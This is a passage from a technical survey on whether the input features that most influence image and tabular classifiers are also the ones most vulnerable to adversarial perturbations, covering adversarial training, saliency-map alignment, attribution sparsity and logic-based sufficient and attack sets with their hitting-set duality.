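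A feature's weight affects how much of its contribution is left after the attack, but whether that amount is positive depends only on whether $|x_i|$ exceeds $\epsilon$. In the worked example, the strong feature's contribution stays positive because its value of 1 is larger than 0.3, and the weak features' contributions do not because their value of 0.2 is smaller. Doubling the strong feature's weight would double both its gradient and the damage an attacker could do through it, but the feature would still keep 70% of its contribution.

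The same comparison applies across a whole dataset if a feature's value is replaced by its average agreement with the label. Tsipras and colleagues reason that, roughly, an input feature is worth using against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker only if $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|\ge\epsilon$. They checked this with linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the attack budget. A classifier given standard training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

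Which features count as vulnerable also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker in the worked example could move each feature by only 0.1, the weak features would still contribute 1 and the strong one 0.9, so the prediction would not change. With a budget above 1, even the strong feature would favor the wrong answer. With a budget between 0.2 and 1, a classifier does better under attack if it ignores the weak features. If it put all its weight on the strong feature, its score would still be 0.7 under a budget of 0.3, and its most influential feature would also be its most robust one.

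## The case that they coincide in networks trained to resist attack

Researchers who expect salient and robust features to coincide think that adversarial training pushes deep networks towards relying on strong features alone. The first evidence came from Tsipras and colleagues, who computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel for standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Viewed as images, the standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Tsipras and colleagues only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get recognisable pictures from a standard network's gradients.

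Tsipras and colleagues also attacked these networks with budgets far larger than those used in training. Attacks on a standard network produced images that looked like noisy copies of the originals, while attacks on a robust network often produced images that looked like members of another class. These attacks follow the gradient, so the changes that most influence a robust network are apparently ones that people would also find meaningful. Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to the choice of training budget. People ignore small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them should come to rely on the same things as people do. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because two observers can ignore the same changes and still rely on different features. Tsipras and colleagues describe their experiments as exploratory, and credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar finding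 for networks trained with a penalty on large gradients.

### Why distance from the boundary might produce a clearer map

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues quantified the visual impression in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measure a network's robustness at an image $x$ by its $\ell_2$ distance $\rho(x)$ to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

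Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of $w^\top x$. To change the label, an attacker has to shift the score by $|w^\top x|$. A change $e$ shifts it by $w^\top e$, which is at most $\|w\|_2\|e\|_2$ and reaches that value when $e$ is parallel to $w$. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and $w$. Since $w$ is also the gradient of the score, the same expression measures how closely the gradient points along the image. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment, and define it for any network with score $\Psi$ as

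$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

For this linear classifier, robustness and alignment are the same number. An image with two pixels, $x=(3,4)$, has length 5. With weights $(1,0)$, the image is 3 away from the boundary. With weights $(3,4)$, it is 5 away, the greatest distance possible, and the saliency map is a copy of the image. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change either distance.

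Adding a constant $b$ to the classifier's score is enough to break the equality between alignment and distance to the boundary. With weights $(4,-3)$ and $b=10$, the gradient is perpendicular to the image, so the alignment is 0, but the distance to the boundary is $10/5 = 2$. This classifier resists small attacks even though its saliency map looks nothing like the image.

Deep networks that use ReLU have the same problem in a more complicated form. Close to a given image, such a network is linear apart from a constant. If its layers contain no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), then doubling every pixel doubles every score, and each score equals $x^\top\nabla\Psi_i(x)$ exactly. With biases, the score for class $i$ is

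$$\Psi_i(x) = x^\top\nabla\Psi_i(x) + \beta_i(x)$$

where $\beta_i$ adds up the biases, each multiplied by the score's sensitivity to it. Having more than two classes adds another complication. A saliency map usually shows the gradient $g$ of the predicted class's score, but the distance to the boundary depends on that score's lead over its nearest rival. Let $h$ be the gradient of this lead and $\beta$ the difference between the two classes' bias terms. Etmann and colleagues estimate the distance by treating the network as linear all the way to the boundary, and show that

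$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{|x^\top h+\beta|}{\|h\|_2} \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;+\; \|x\|_2\,\Big\|\frac{h}{\|h\|_2}-\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big\|_2 \;+\; \frac{|\beta|}{\|h\|_2}$$

The middle term on the right is large if the map of the predicted class points in a different direction from the map of its lead, and the last term is large if the biases contribute much of that lead. When both terms are small, a network can be robust only if its gradients align with its images, but when either is large, it can be robust without any alignment. The inequality sets only an upper limit on robustness, so a network with high alignment may still be easy to attack.

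### Averages that rise without a link for each image

To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues needed networks that differed in robustness but in little else. They added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared length of the loss gradient, instead of using adversarial training, and varied the penalty's strength. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet at seven strengths. They measured each network's robustness with three kinds of attack on 1,000 images, and with the linear estimate. Since alignment is divided by the length of the gradient, the penalty couldn't raise alignment just by making gradients smaller.

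On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness on every measure of robustness used. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. Among individual images in an MNIST network, those further from the decision boundary had clearly higher alignment, but individual images in the ImageNet networks showed no visible correlation between distance and alignment.

The linear estimate of distance doesn't seem to be the cause, because on both datasets it correlated closely with the distance found by a strong attack. Etmann and colleagues give a statistical explanation instead. In the ImageNet network, the product of the image and the normalised gradient was negative about as often as positive, with a median near zero. Alignment is the absolute value of this product, so its median measures how widely the products are spread. For example, the products for five images might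 be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in one network and −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in a more robust one. The median alignment doubles from 1 to 2, even if each network is most robust on the image with a product of 0.

The inequality helps to explain why the datasets differ. To compare its terms, Etmann and colleagues first used the gradient of the lead, which removes the middle term and leaves only alignment and bias. In the ImageNet networks, alignment's share of the bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the penalty increased. The networks had become more like a linear classifier without a constant, so robustness and alignment were more closely tied. On MNIST, the alignment term dominated at first, but its share fell later. The levelling-off began at about the robustness where the bias terms suddenly became important. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet requires a very non-linear network, which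 the penalty makes more linear, whereas a small network for digits is nearly linear to begin with, which would explain both patterns.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of whether a map makes sense to people. Black pixels with the value zero add nothing to $x^\top\nabla\Psi$, but marking them lengthens the gradient, so a map that correctly marks the empty background of a "2" has lower alignment as a result. Inverting the colours or shifting the brightness scale changes the alignment too, although people would recognise the same object. Alignment can also rise because the map resembles parts of the image that have nothing to do with the label.

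### Towards the image or towards another class

The large attacks of Tsipras and colleagues turned images into members of other classes, which suggests comparing the gradient with the difference between classes instead of with the image. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier of two classes, the gradient turns towards the line joining the two class averages as the $\ell_2$ budget in adversarial training grows. A standard classifier gives extra weight to directions in which each class varies little, because even a small difference between the averages separates the classes well there, but an attacker can cross that difference with a small perturbation.

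A single line between averages can't describe a deep network, whose boundary bends. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, therefore compared the gradient at each image with the direction to the closest possible image of another class. They regard Etmann's bound as relatively loose because of the bias terms. In their own argument, a flat boundary separates two images $x$ and $x'$ of different classes and is the nearest boundary to both. The two distances to the boundary then add up to the part of the line between the images that is perpendicular to it:

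$$\rho(x)+\rho(x') = \|x'-x\|_2\,\cos\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between that line and the gradient of the rival class's lead. For an artificial dataset whose two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the relation predicts that robustness divided by $\cos\phi$ should be 0.15. The measured ratios were between 0.148 and 0.151.

Nobody knows which possible image of another class is closest to a given real image, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimated it with generative networks, which learn to produce new images. The table gives the average cosine between the gradient and each direction, where 1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular.

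| Dataset | Along the image, standard network | Along the image, robust network | Towards another class, standard network | Towards another class, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.181 |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s only | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.041 |

Adversarial training increased every cosine, and the robust networks' gradients pointed more towards another class than along the image, but the cosines were still small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, ignoring the sign. The robust network's 0.031 is about twice that and corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. Errors in the estimated images probably lower the cosines for the other class, but not those for the image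 itself. A map can also look clear without a high cosine. If it traces an object's edges with positive values on one side and negative values on the other, its products with the image's pixel values would nearly cancel out when summed. The geometric results therefore explain only part of what people see in these maps.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also trained networks with six or seven different attack budgets on each dataset, to see whether the more robust networks had higher alignment. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.99 for both directions. On the full MNIST, it was 0.90 for the direction towards another class but only 0.19 for the direction along the image, which fits the levelling-off that Etmann and colleagues found. On the chest X-rays, it was 0.28 for the direction towards another class and 0.66 for the direction along the image. Neither alignment measure predicts robustness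 reliably across datasets.

### How adversarial training removes weak features

Clearer maps could also come from the network using fewer features. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied this for networks with one layer, such as logistic regression. The loss in such a network has the form $\ell(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\ell$ is a convex function that never decreases. The strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack, which is again the gradient-sign attack, raises the loss to

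$$\ell\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w^\top x\big)$$

Every unit of weight now costs $\epsilon$, whether or not the feature is useful. Let $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ be the strength of feature $i$, after shifting the feature so that its averages for the two labels lie equally far from zero. Suppose its weight has the correct sign, and that the feature is independent of the others once the label is known. Then an average training step changes the size of the weight by at most

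$$c\,(|a_i|-\epsilon)$$

where $c\ge 0$ is the average slope of the loss. If the budget exceeds the feature's strength, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster the larger the gap. If the feature is stronger than the budget, a small weight can grow. This is the same threshold that Tsipras and colleagues derived for whether a feature is worth using under attack, but here it describes how training enforces it. Weights with the wrong sign shrink too, at a rate that increases with the budget.

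In the linear example, the strong feature has a value of 1 and each of the hundred weak features has a value of 0.2. An attack budget of 0.3 is larger than the weak values but smaller than the strong one, so if these values are typical of the data, adversarial training pushes the weak weights towards zero. With those weights at zero, the score is 1 and an attack can lower it only to 0.7, so the one feature that still influences the prediction is also robust.

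The theorem covers only the average update in a single training step, not the weights at the end of training, and its independence assumption is doubtful for neighbouring pixels. But the relation between weights and explanations is exact in a one-layer network. Integrated gradients divide the change in output among the features in proportion to $(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution.

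Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether attributions also become sparser, or concentrated on fewer input features, in deep networks. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 if a single feature has all the attribution. They also trained comparison networks without attacks but with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds a term proportional to $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss and is a common way to remove unneeded weights. The figures below are for integrated gradients and compare each network with a standard one.

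| Dataset | Type of network | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, $\ell_1$ penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | One layer | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (email) | One layer | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

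With one layer, the $\ell_1$ penalty makes attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training does, as one would expect if sparse attributions come from sparse weights. The penalty is much less effective in the deep networks, so something other than sparse weights must make the attributions of robust deep networks sparse, and the one-layer theorem doesn't identify it.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found larger effects for plain gradients. Adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. The budget there was much smaller, and the trained network had hardly become robust, with only 12.2% accuracy under attack.

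### Sparse gradients depend on the norm

An October 2026 paper goes some way towards explaining the deep networks. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analysed ReLU networks with two layers and a close variant of adversarial training. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit while the attack budget and the usual penalty on large weights shrink to zero at the same rate. They proved that, in the limit, training selects a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible loss on clean data and, among all such classifiers, one that minimises

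$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\big] + \kappa\,C(f)$$

Here $C(f)$ measures how large the weights have to be to represent $f$, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two shrinking quantities. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Penalising this norm favours gradients concentrated on few pixels. For example, the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$ have about the same straight-line length, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 1.42. Unlike an $\ell_1$ penalty on weights, this term acts directly on the input gradient, which may be why adversarial training does so much better in deep networks.

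Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with two-dimensional data. In one square of the input space, both labels are equally likely, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. Standard training produced a wiggly boundary that fitted individual training points. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced a boundary mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended on one input feature at a time. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary, and both features mattered.

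They found the same dependence on the norm in much larger networks than their theorem covers. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets gave smaller and sparser gradients. Even budgets too small to noticeably reduce clean accuracy had an effect. One of their sparsity measures, the number of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, would also rise if the whole gradient shrank, but a measure that ignores the gradient's overall size showed the same trend. By that measure, training against $\ell_2$ attacks did not increase sparsity on CIFAR-10. Yet when Tsipras and colleagues attacked networks trained under either norm, the attacked images resembled other classes, so sparsity can't be the only reason robust networks respond to recognisable features.

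Etmann's argument concerns straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance and Chalasani's concerns $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A change that makes a classifier more robust to one kind of attack can make it less robust to the other. Removing the weak weights from the linear example increases the size of the smallest successful $\ell_\infty$ attack from 0.27 to 1, but reduces the size of the smallest successful $\ell_2$ attack from 2.12 to 1. The saliency map also becomes sparser and less like the input, with the cosine between gradient and input falling from 0.95 to 0.45.

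### Stable attributions and adversarial training

Chalasani and colleagues also connected adversarial training with the stability of explanations, that is, with how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They added a penalty for unstable attributions to the ordinary loss $L$ of a one-layer network and proved that the result equals the adversarial loss:

$$L(x) + \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\big\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

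The term $\mathrm{IG}^L(x,x')$ divides the difference in loss between $x$ and a nearby input $x'$ among the features, and by completeness these attributions add up to the whole difference. The worst attack moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the attributions have the same sign and their absolute values add up to the total increase in loss. Training for stable attributions is therefore the same task as training against attacks.

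The penalty is only a proxy for stability in the ordinary sense, because it measures the attribution of the loss between two inputs rather than the difference between the explanations a user would see for each. The connection is also looser in deep networks. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps more consistent when noise was added to the input, but on all three datasets it made the maps change more relative to the change in the network's output.

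### Gradients that point at the real boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, attribute robust models' clearer saliency maps to the shape of the decision boundary. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular to that boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows exactly which combination of features separates the labels.

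A ReLU network divides the space of images into many regions and is linear within each. The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the boundary that the network would have if that region's linear function applied everywhere. But the real boundary may lie in another region, with a different linear function. The saliency map then describes a boundary that doesn't exist near the image.

How far the map can go wrong depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Let $x'$ be the closest point on the boundary, $n$ the gradient there, and $\lambda$ the most that the gradient changes per unit of distance around $x$. Then

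$$\|n-\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

Wang and colleagues infer that robust networks should have more accurate gradients, because their gradients change more slowly. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee this, because inputs to a robust network also lie farther from the boundary, which loosens the bound. The bound tightens only if $\lambda$ falls by more than the distance grows.

Their measurements go in the predicted direction. They used several attacks to find the boundary nearest each image, then compared the gradient there with the gradient at the image. In ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, the average difference was 8.48 for standard training, 2.25 and 1.61 for training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255 and 8/255, and 0.41 for training against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 3. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's difference was 59.9. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than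 2 apart, so they evidently didn't rescale the gradients to the same length. Robust networks have smaller gradients, so part of the fall must come from gradient size, and we can't tell from these figures how much closer the directions became.

A second result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If standard networks have noisy maps because their gradients miss the nearest boundary, then using the gradient at that boundary should give better maps. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each map located the object, using boxes people had drawn around it. For the standard network, the map from the boundary scored the same as the ordinary one on three of four measures and slightly worse on the fourth. Averaging gradients along the path from the boundary to the image did improve the scores. For example, it placed 0.54 of the attribution inside the box, compared with 0.50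 for ordinary integrated gradients. The same method reached 0.74 on the robust network. This suggests that adversarial training not only makes the gradient a better guide to the boundary but also changes the boundary so that crossing it requires changes to the object.

The geometry also connects this case with the argument that influential features are the vulnerable ones. The shortest path to the boundary is the smallest successful $\ell_2$ attack, so an attacker can use a gradient perpendicular to the real boundary to find exactly which pixels to change. In a robust network, the salient pixels are still the most efficient ones to attack. They can count as robust because the attacker has to change them a lot, and because holding them fixed prevents the most efficient attacks.

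### How linear the network and how large the budget

The gradient at an image identifies the pixels that protect its label only if the gradient's direction changes little between the image and the decision boundary. Etmann and colleagues found that the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary tracks the real distance closely. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that the estimate nearly equaled the real distance for only a minority of their datasets and training methods. Both findings can hold because an estimate that is too high or too low for every image can still rank the images well. But ranking images by robustness is easier than ranking the pixels within one image, which depends on the gradient's direction. Simpler data and training that smooths the network improve the linear approximation, while a larger attack budget makes it worse because the attack moves further from the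 image.

The budget also has to exceed the strengths of some features but not others. In Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, the adversarially trained classifier keeps its accuracy against any $\ell_\infty$ budget below 1. At a budget of 1, an attacker can erase the difference between the strong feature's two values. By Chalasani's rule, a budget larger than every feature's strength shrinks all the weights, so nothing stays salient. A budget smaller than every feature's strength does not cause training to remove any of them. The linear example leaves a wide range of suitable budgets. But where feature strengths form a continuum, any budget large enough to remove some features leaves others only slightly stronger than the budget. These can still be salient even though an attacker can remove almost all of their contribution.

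## The logical view: sufficient sets and attack sets determine each other

A gradient describes a network at one point, and the arguments so far depend on how far from that point the description holds. Researchers who use logic to explain networks do not use the gradient. They treat the trained network as a fixed function and consider every change an attacker could make within the budget. They then look for sets of features that are enough to keep the prediction and sets that are enough to change it.

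Take an input $x$, a norm and a budget $\epsilon$, and let $f(x)$ be the predicted label. A set $S$ of input features guarantees the prediction if

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\;\text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\text{ and }\delta_i=0\text{ for all }i\in S$$

A set $A$ allows an attack if

$$f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\;\text{ for some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\text{ and }\delta_i=0\text{ for all }i\notin A$$

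A sufficient set, as before, is a minimal set that guarantees the prediction. An attack set is a minimal set that allows an attack, so removing any member leaves a set that doesn't allow one. In the logic literature, sufficient sets are known as abductive explanations, because they explain why the network predicts this label, and attack sets as contrastive explanations, because they explain why it doesn't predict another.

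Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features can't weaken the guarantee. An attack set likewise remains one when it grows, because freeing more features can't stop an attack. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form an attack set.

### Why each family fixes the other

Every sufficient set $S$ shares at least one feature with every attack set $A$. An attacker can change the prediction by changing only features in $A$. If $S$ and $A$ had no feature in common, every feature in $S$ would keep its original value during this attack, so the prediction could not change.

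Conversely, any set $H$ that shares a feature with every attack set guarantees the prediction. If it did not, some attack within the budget would change the prediction without changing any feature in $H$. The features that this attack changes would then contain an attack set that shares no feature with $H$, contrary to the assumption.

A set therefore guarantees the prediction exactly when it contains a feature from every attack set, and the sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do so. Likewise, a set $A$ allows an attack exactly when it contains a feature from every sufficient set. If $A$ contains no feature from some sufficient set, that sufficient set stays fixed and guarantees the prediction. If $A$ doesn't allow an attack, the features outside $A$ guarantee the prediction, so they contain a sufficient set. The attack sets are therefore the minimal sets that contain a feature from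 every sufficient set. This two-way relation is called hitting-set duality. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was designed or trained, and it holds for any norm and budget.

Raymond Reiter found the original version in the 1980s, in work on diagnosing faulty systems. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied the idea to adversarial examples in a global form that does not start from a particular input. Their explanations are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a label for every input with those values, and their counterexamples are minimal sets of values that guarantee some other label. Each explanation must disagree with each counterexample on the value of at least one feature. Otherwise an input could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels.

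Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with rules for deciding whether to wait for a restaurant table. One explanation for waiting is that the restaurant has some customers and the expected wait is no more than an hour. One counterexample is that the restaurant is expensive and either empty or full. The two conflict on the number of customers.

A year later, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved the duality for a single input. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) added the norm and the budget, so the result applies to adversarial examples as security researchers define them. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extended the proof to inputs with missing values.

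The duality can also be used to check whether a list of explanations is complete. In an example from the 2020 paper, a decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" if the text is long, or if it is a short follow-up by an unknown author. For a short text that starts a new thread and has a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only sufficient set. If that were the only one, changing the thread alone would be an attack, but the tree still predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author. The attack sets are {length} and {author, thread}, so {length, author} must also be a sufficient set.

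*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, as a consequence, a feature belongs to some sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some attack set. If a feature in a sufficient set is freed, the remaining features no longer guarantee the prediction, so there is some attack set with which they share no feature. The full sufficient set did share a feature with that attack set, so the freed feature must belong to both. The same argument works in the other direction.

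If "salient" means belonging to some sufficient set and "vulnerable" means belonging to some attack set, then the salient and the vulnerable input features are always the same, in both standard and robust networks. Only the way these features are grouped into sets differs. This result gives limited information because membership is all or nothing. A pixel counts even if it belongs to only one set among millions, so with a large budget most of an image may qualify. The result also applies only to input features, not to learned features that predict the label but are not robust.

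### All, any or most of three features

Three small classifiers show how different the groupings can be. Each takes three binary features, and the input is (1,1,1). The attacker may change any number of features.

| The classifier answers "yes" if… | Sufficient sets | Attack sets |
|---|---|---|
| all three features are 1 (AND) | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| at least one feature is 1 (OR) | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} |
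| at least two features are 1 (majority) | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |

Under AND, an attacker needs to change only one feature, so guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing all three. Under OR, fixing any one feature is enough, and an attacker has to change all three. Under majority, the sufficient sets and the attack sets are identical, so explanations and attacks are not always distinct sets. If the attacker's budget is only one feature, the AND row stays the same, but the OR and majority classifiers have no attack sets. Their predictions are then safe with nothing fixed, so their only sufficient set is the empty set.

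More generally, if an input has $k$ attack sets that don't overlap, every sufficient set needs at least $k$ features, one from each. Inputs with many small attack sets therefore have long explanations. Recent measurements suggest that ordinary networks are closer to AND than to OR. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) trained small ReLU networks on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 columns and explained 3,755 predictions. The attack sets they found had a mean of 2.1 features and a median of 1, while the sufficient sets had a mean of 19.7 and a median of 15. They imposed no budget, so an attacker could move a feature to any value it can take. A smaller budget would rule out some of the attacks and could make the explanations shorter.

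The opposite pattern, OR, also occurs. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained networks to tell handwritten 5s from 6s, turned every pixel black or white, and let only a small patch of pixels vary. For one "5" with a 20-pixel patch, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each, since keeping any one of the pixels black was enough for a "5". The only counterexample made all 20 white, which produced a "6". A "6" with a 7-pixel patch behaved the same way with the colours reversed. They chose patches that were important to the digit and fixed the rest of the image, so these results don't show how common the OR pattern is in whole images.

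### One classifier at every budget

Huang and Marques-Silva's own example shows how the sets depend on the budget. Their classifier has three real-valued features and predicts class 1 if

$$0<x_1<2\quad\text{and}\quad 4x_1\ge x_2+x_3$$

and class 0 otherwise. The input is again (1,1,1), which belongs to class 1. For an $\ell_1$ budget of 1, they report that {1} is both the only sufficient set and the only attack set. With no limit on the changes, the only sufficient set is {1,2,3}. They do not say where one answer gives way to the other, but this is easy to work out.

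At (1,1,1), the left side of the second condition exceeds the right side by 2. Lowering $x_1$ by one unit closes this gap by 4, while raising $x_2$ or $x_3$ by one unit closes it by only 1. The cheapest $\ell_1$ attack therefore changes only $x_1$ and succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. (Huang and Marques-Silva mention attacks that set $x_1$ to 0 or 2, but these cost twice as much.) An attacker who can't touch $x_1$ has to raise $x_2$, $x_3$ or both by more than 2 in total. This gives three ranges:

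- With a budget of up to 0.5, no attack exists and the sufficient set is empty.
- With a budget above 0.5 and up to 2, {1} is the only sufficient set and the only attack set.
- With a budget above 2, the attack sets are {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only sufficient set is {1,2,3}.

The $\ell_\infty$ norm gives a more varied picture, because each feature can then move by the full $\epsilon$. Freeing $x_1$ closes the gap by $4\epsilon$, and freeing $x_2$ or $x_3$ closes it by a further $\epsilon$ each. An attack succeeds if the total exceeds 2, which gives the following sets:

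| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Attack sets | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} |

As the budget grows, the classifier goes from behaving like OR to behaving like AND, and for some budgets in between, the explanation and the attack are the same single feature. A saliency map would look the same at every budget, with $x_1$ four times as bright as each of the other two features. The map is a good guide between 0.5 and 1, where only $x_1$ matters. But just above 1/3, fixing $x_2$ protects the prediction as well as fixing $x_1$ does, and above 2, an attacker can flip the prediction without changing $x_1$.

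The table also contradicts a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva that the number of sufficient sets never falls as the budget grows. Here it falls from three to two to one between budgets of 0.35 and 0.7. Their proof supports only the weaker statement that any set of features that allows an attack at one budget also allows one at every larger budget.

### Finding a sufficient set with a robustness checker

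The duality would be of little use for real networks if one had to list every attack set first. Huang and Marques-Silva avoid this by using a verifier, a program that either finds an attack within the budget or proves that none exists. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and run the verifier, letting it change only the features that are free so far.
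3. If the verifier finds an attack, fix the feature again for good. If it proves that no attack exists, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end are a sufficient set.

One pass is enough, because if freeing a feature allowed an attack early on, when most others were fixed, it would still allow one at the end, when fewer are. This takes one verifier run per feature. Swapping the roles of fixed and free features gives an algorithm for attack sets. A variant that tests features in blocks needs fewer runs when the sufficient set is small compared with the input.

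The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm considers the features. In the classifier above, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.45, suppose the algorithm starts with $x_1$. Changing $x_1$ alone isn't enough for an attack, so $x_1$ stays free. Freeing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ as well would allow an attack, so the algorithm fixes both and returns {2,3}. If it starts with $x_3$ and $x_2$, both stay free and it returns {1}. Both sets are sufficient, but the first is twice as large. Freeing the unimportant features first helps keep the explanation short, but this requires estimating which features are important before computing the explanation.

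The verifier must never miss an attack, so an ordinary attack method such as projected gradient descent can't replace it. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed, as it would if the verifier had found an attack. The final set still guarantees the prediction but may include unnecessary features.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, while earlier exact methods could handle only a few tens. They explained three random inputs per network at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, with a limit of 80 minutes for each run of the verifier. Explanations took longer at the larger budget. Each explanation needs one run per input feature, which meant five runs for these networks but would mean 784 for a handwritten digit from MNIST.

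Even when no feature can be dropped from a sufficient set, a different sufficient set may be smaller. The duality gives a way to find the smallest one. The algorithm starts with an empty list of attacks and picks the smallest set of features that contains at least one feature from every attack on the list. It then runs the verifier with those features fixed. If the verifier finds an attack, the algorithm adds the features that the attack changed to the list and picks again. The first set for which the verifier finds no attack is the smallest possible, because every sufficient set must contain a feature from each attack on the list, and no smaller set does. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses this method to find the words that guarantee a text classifier's answer, and speeds it up by looking for attacks that change few words. Picking the smallest set is NP-hard,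 but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that this method is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

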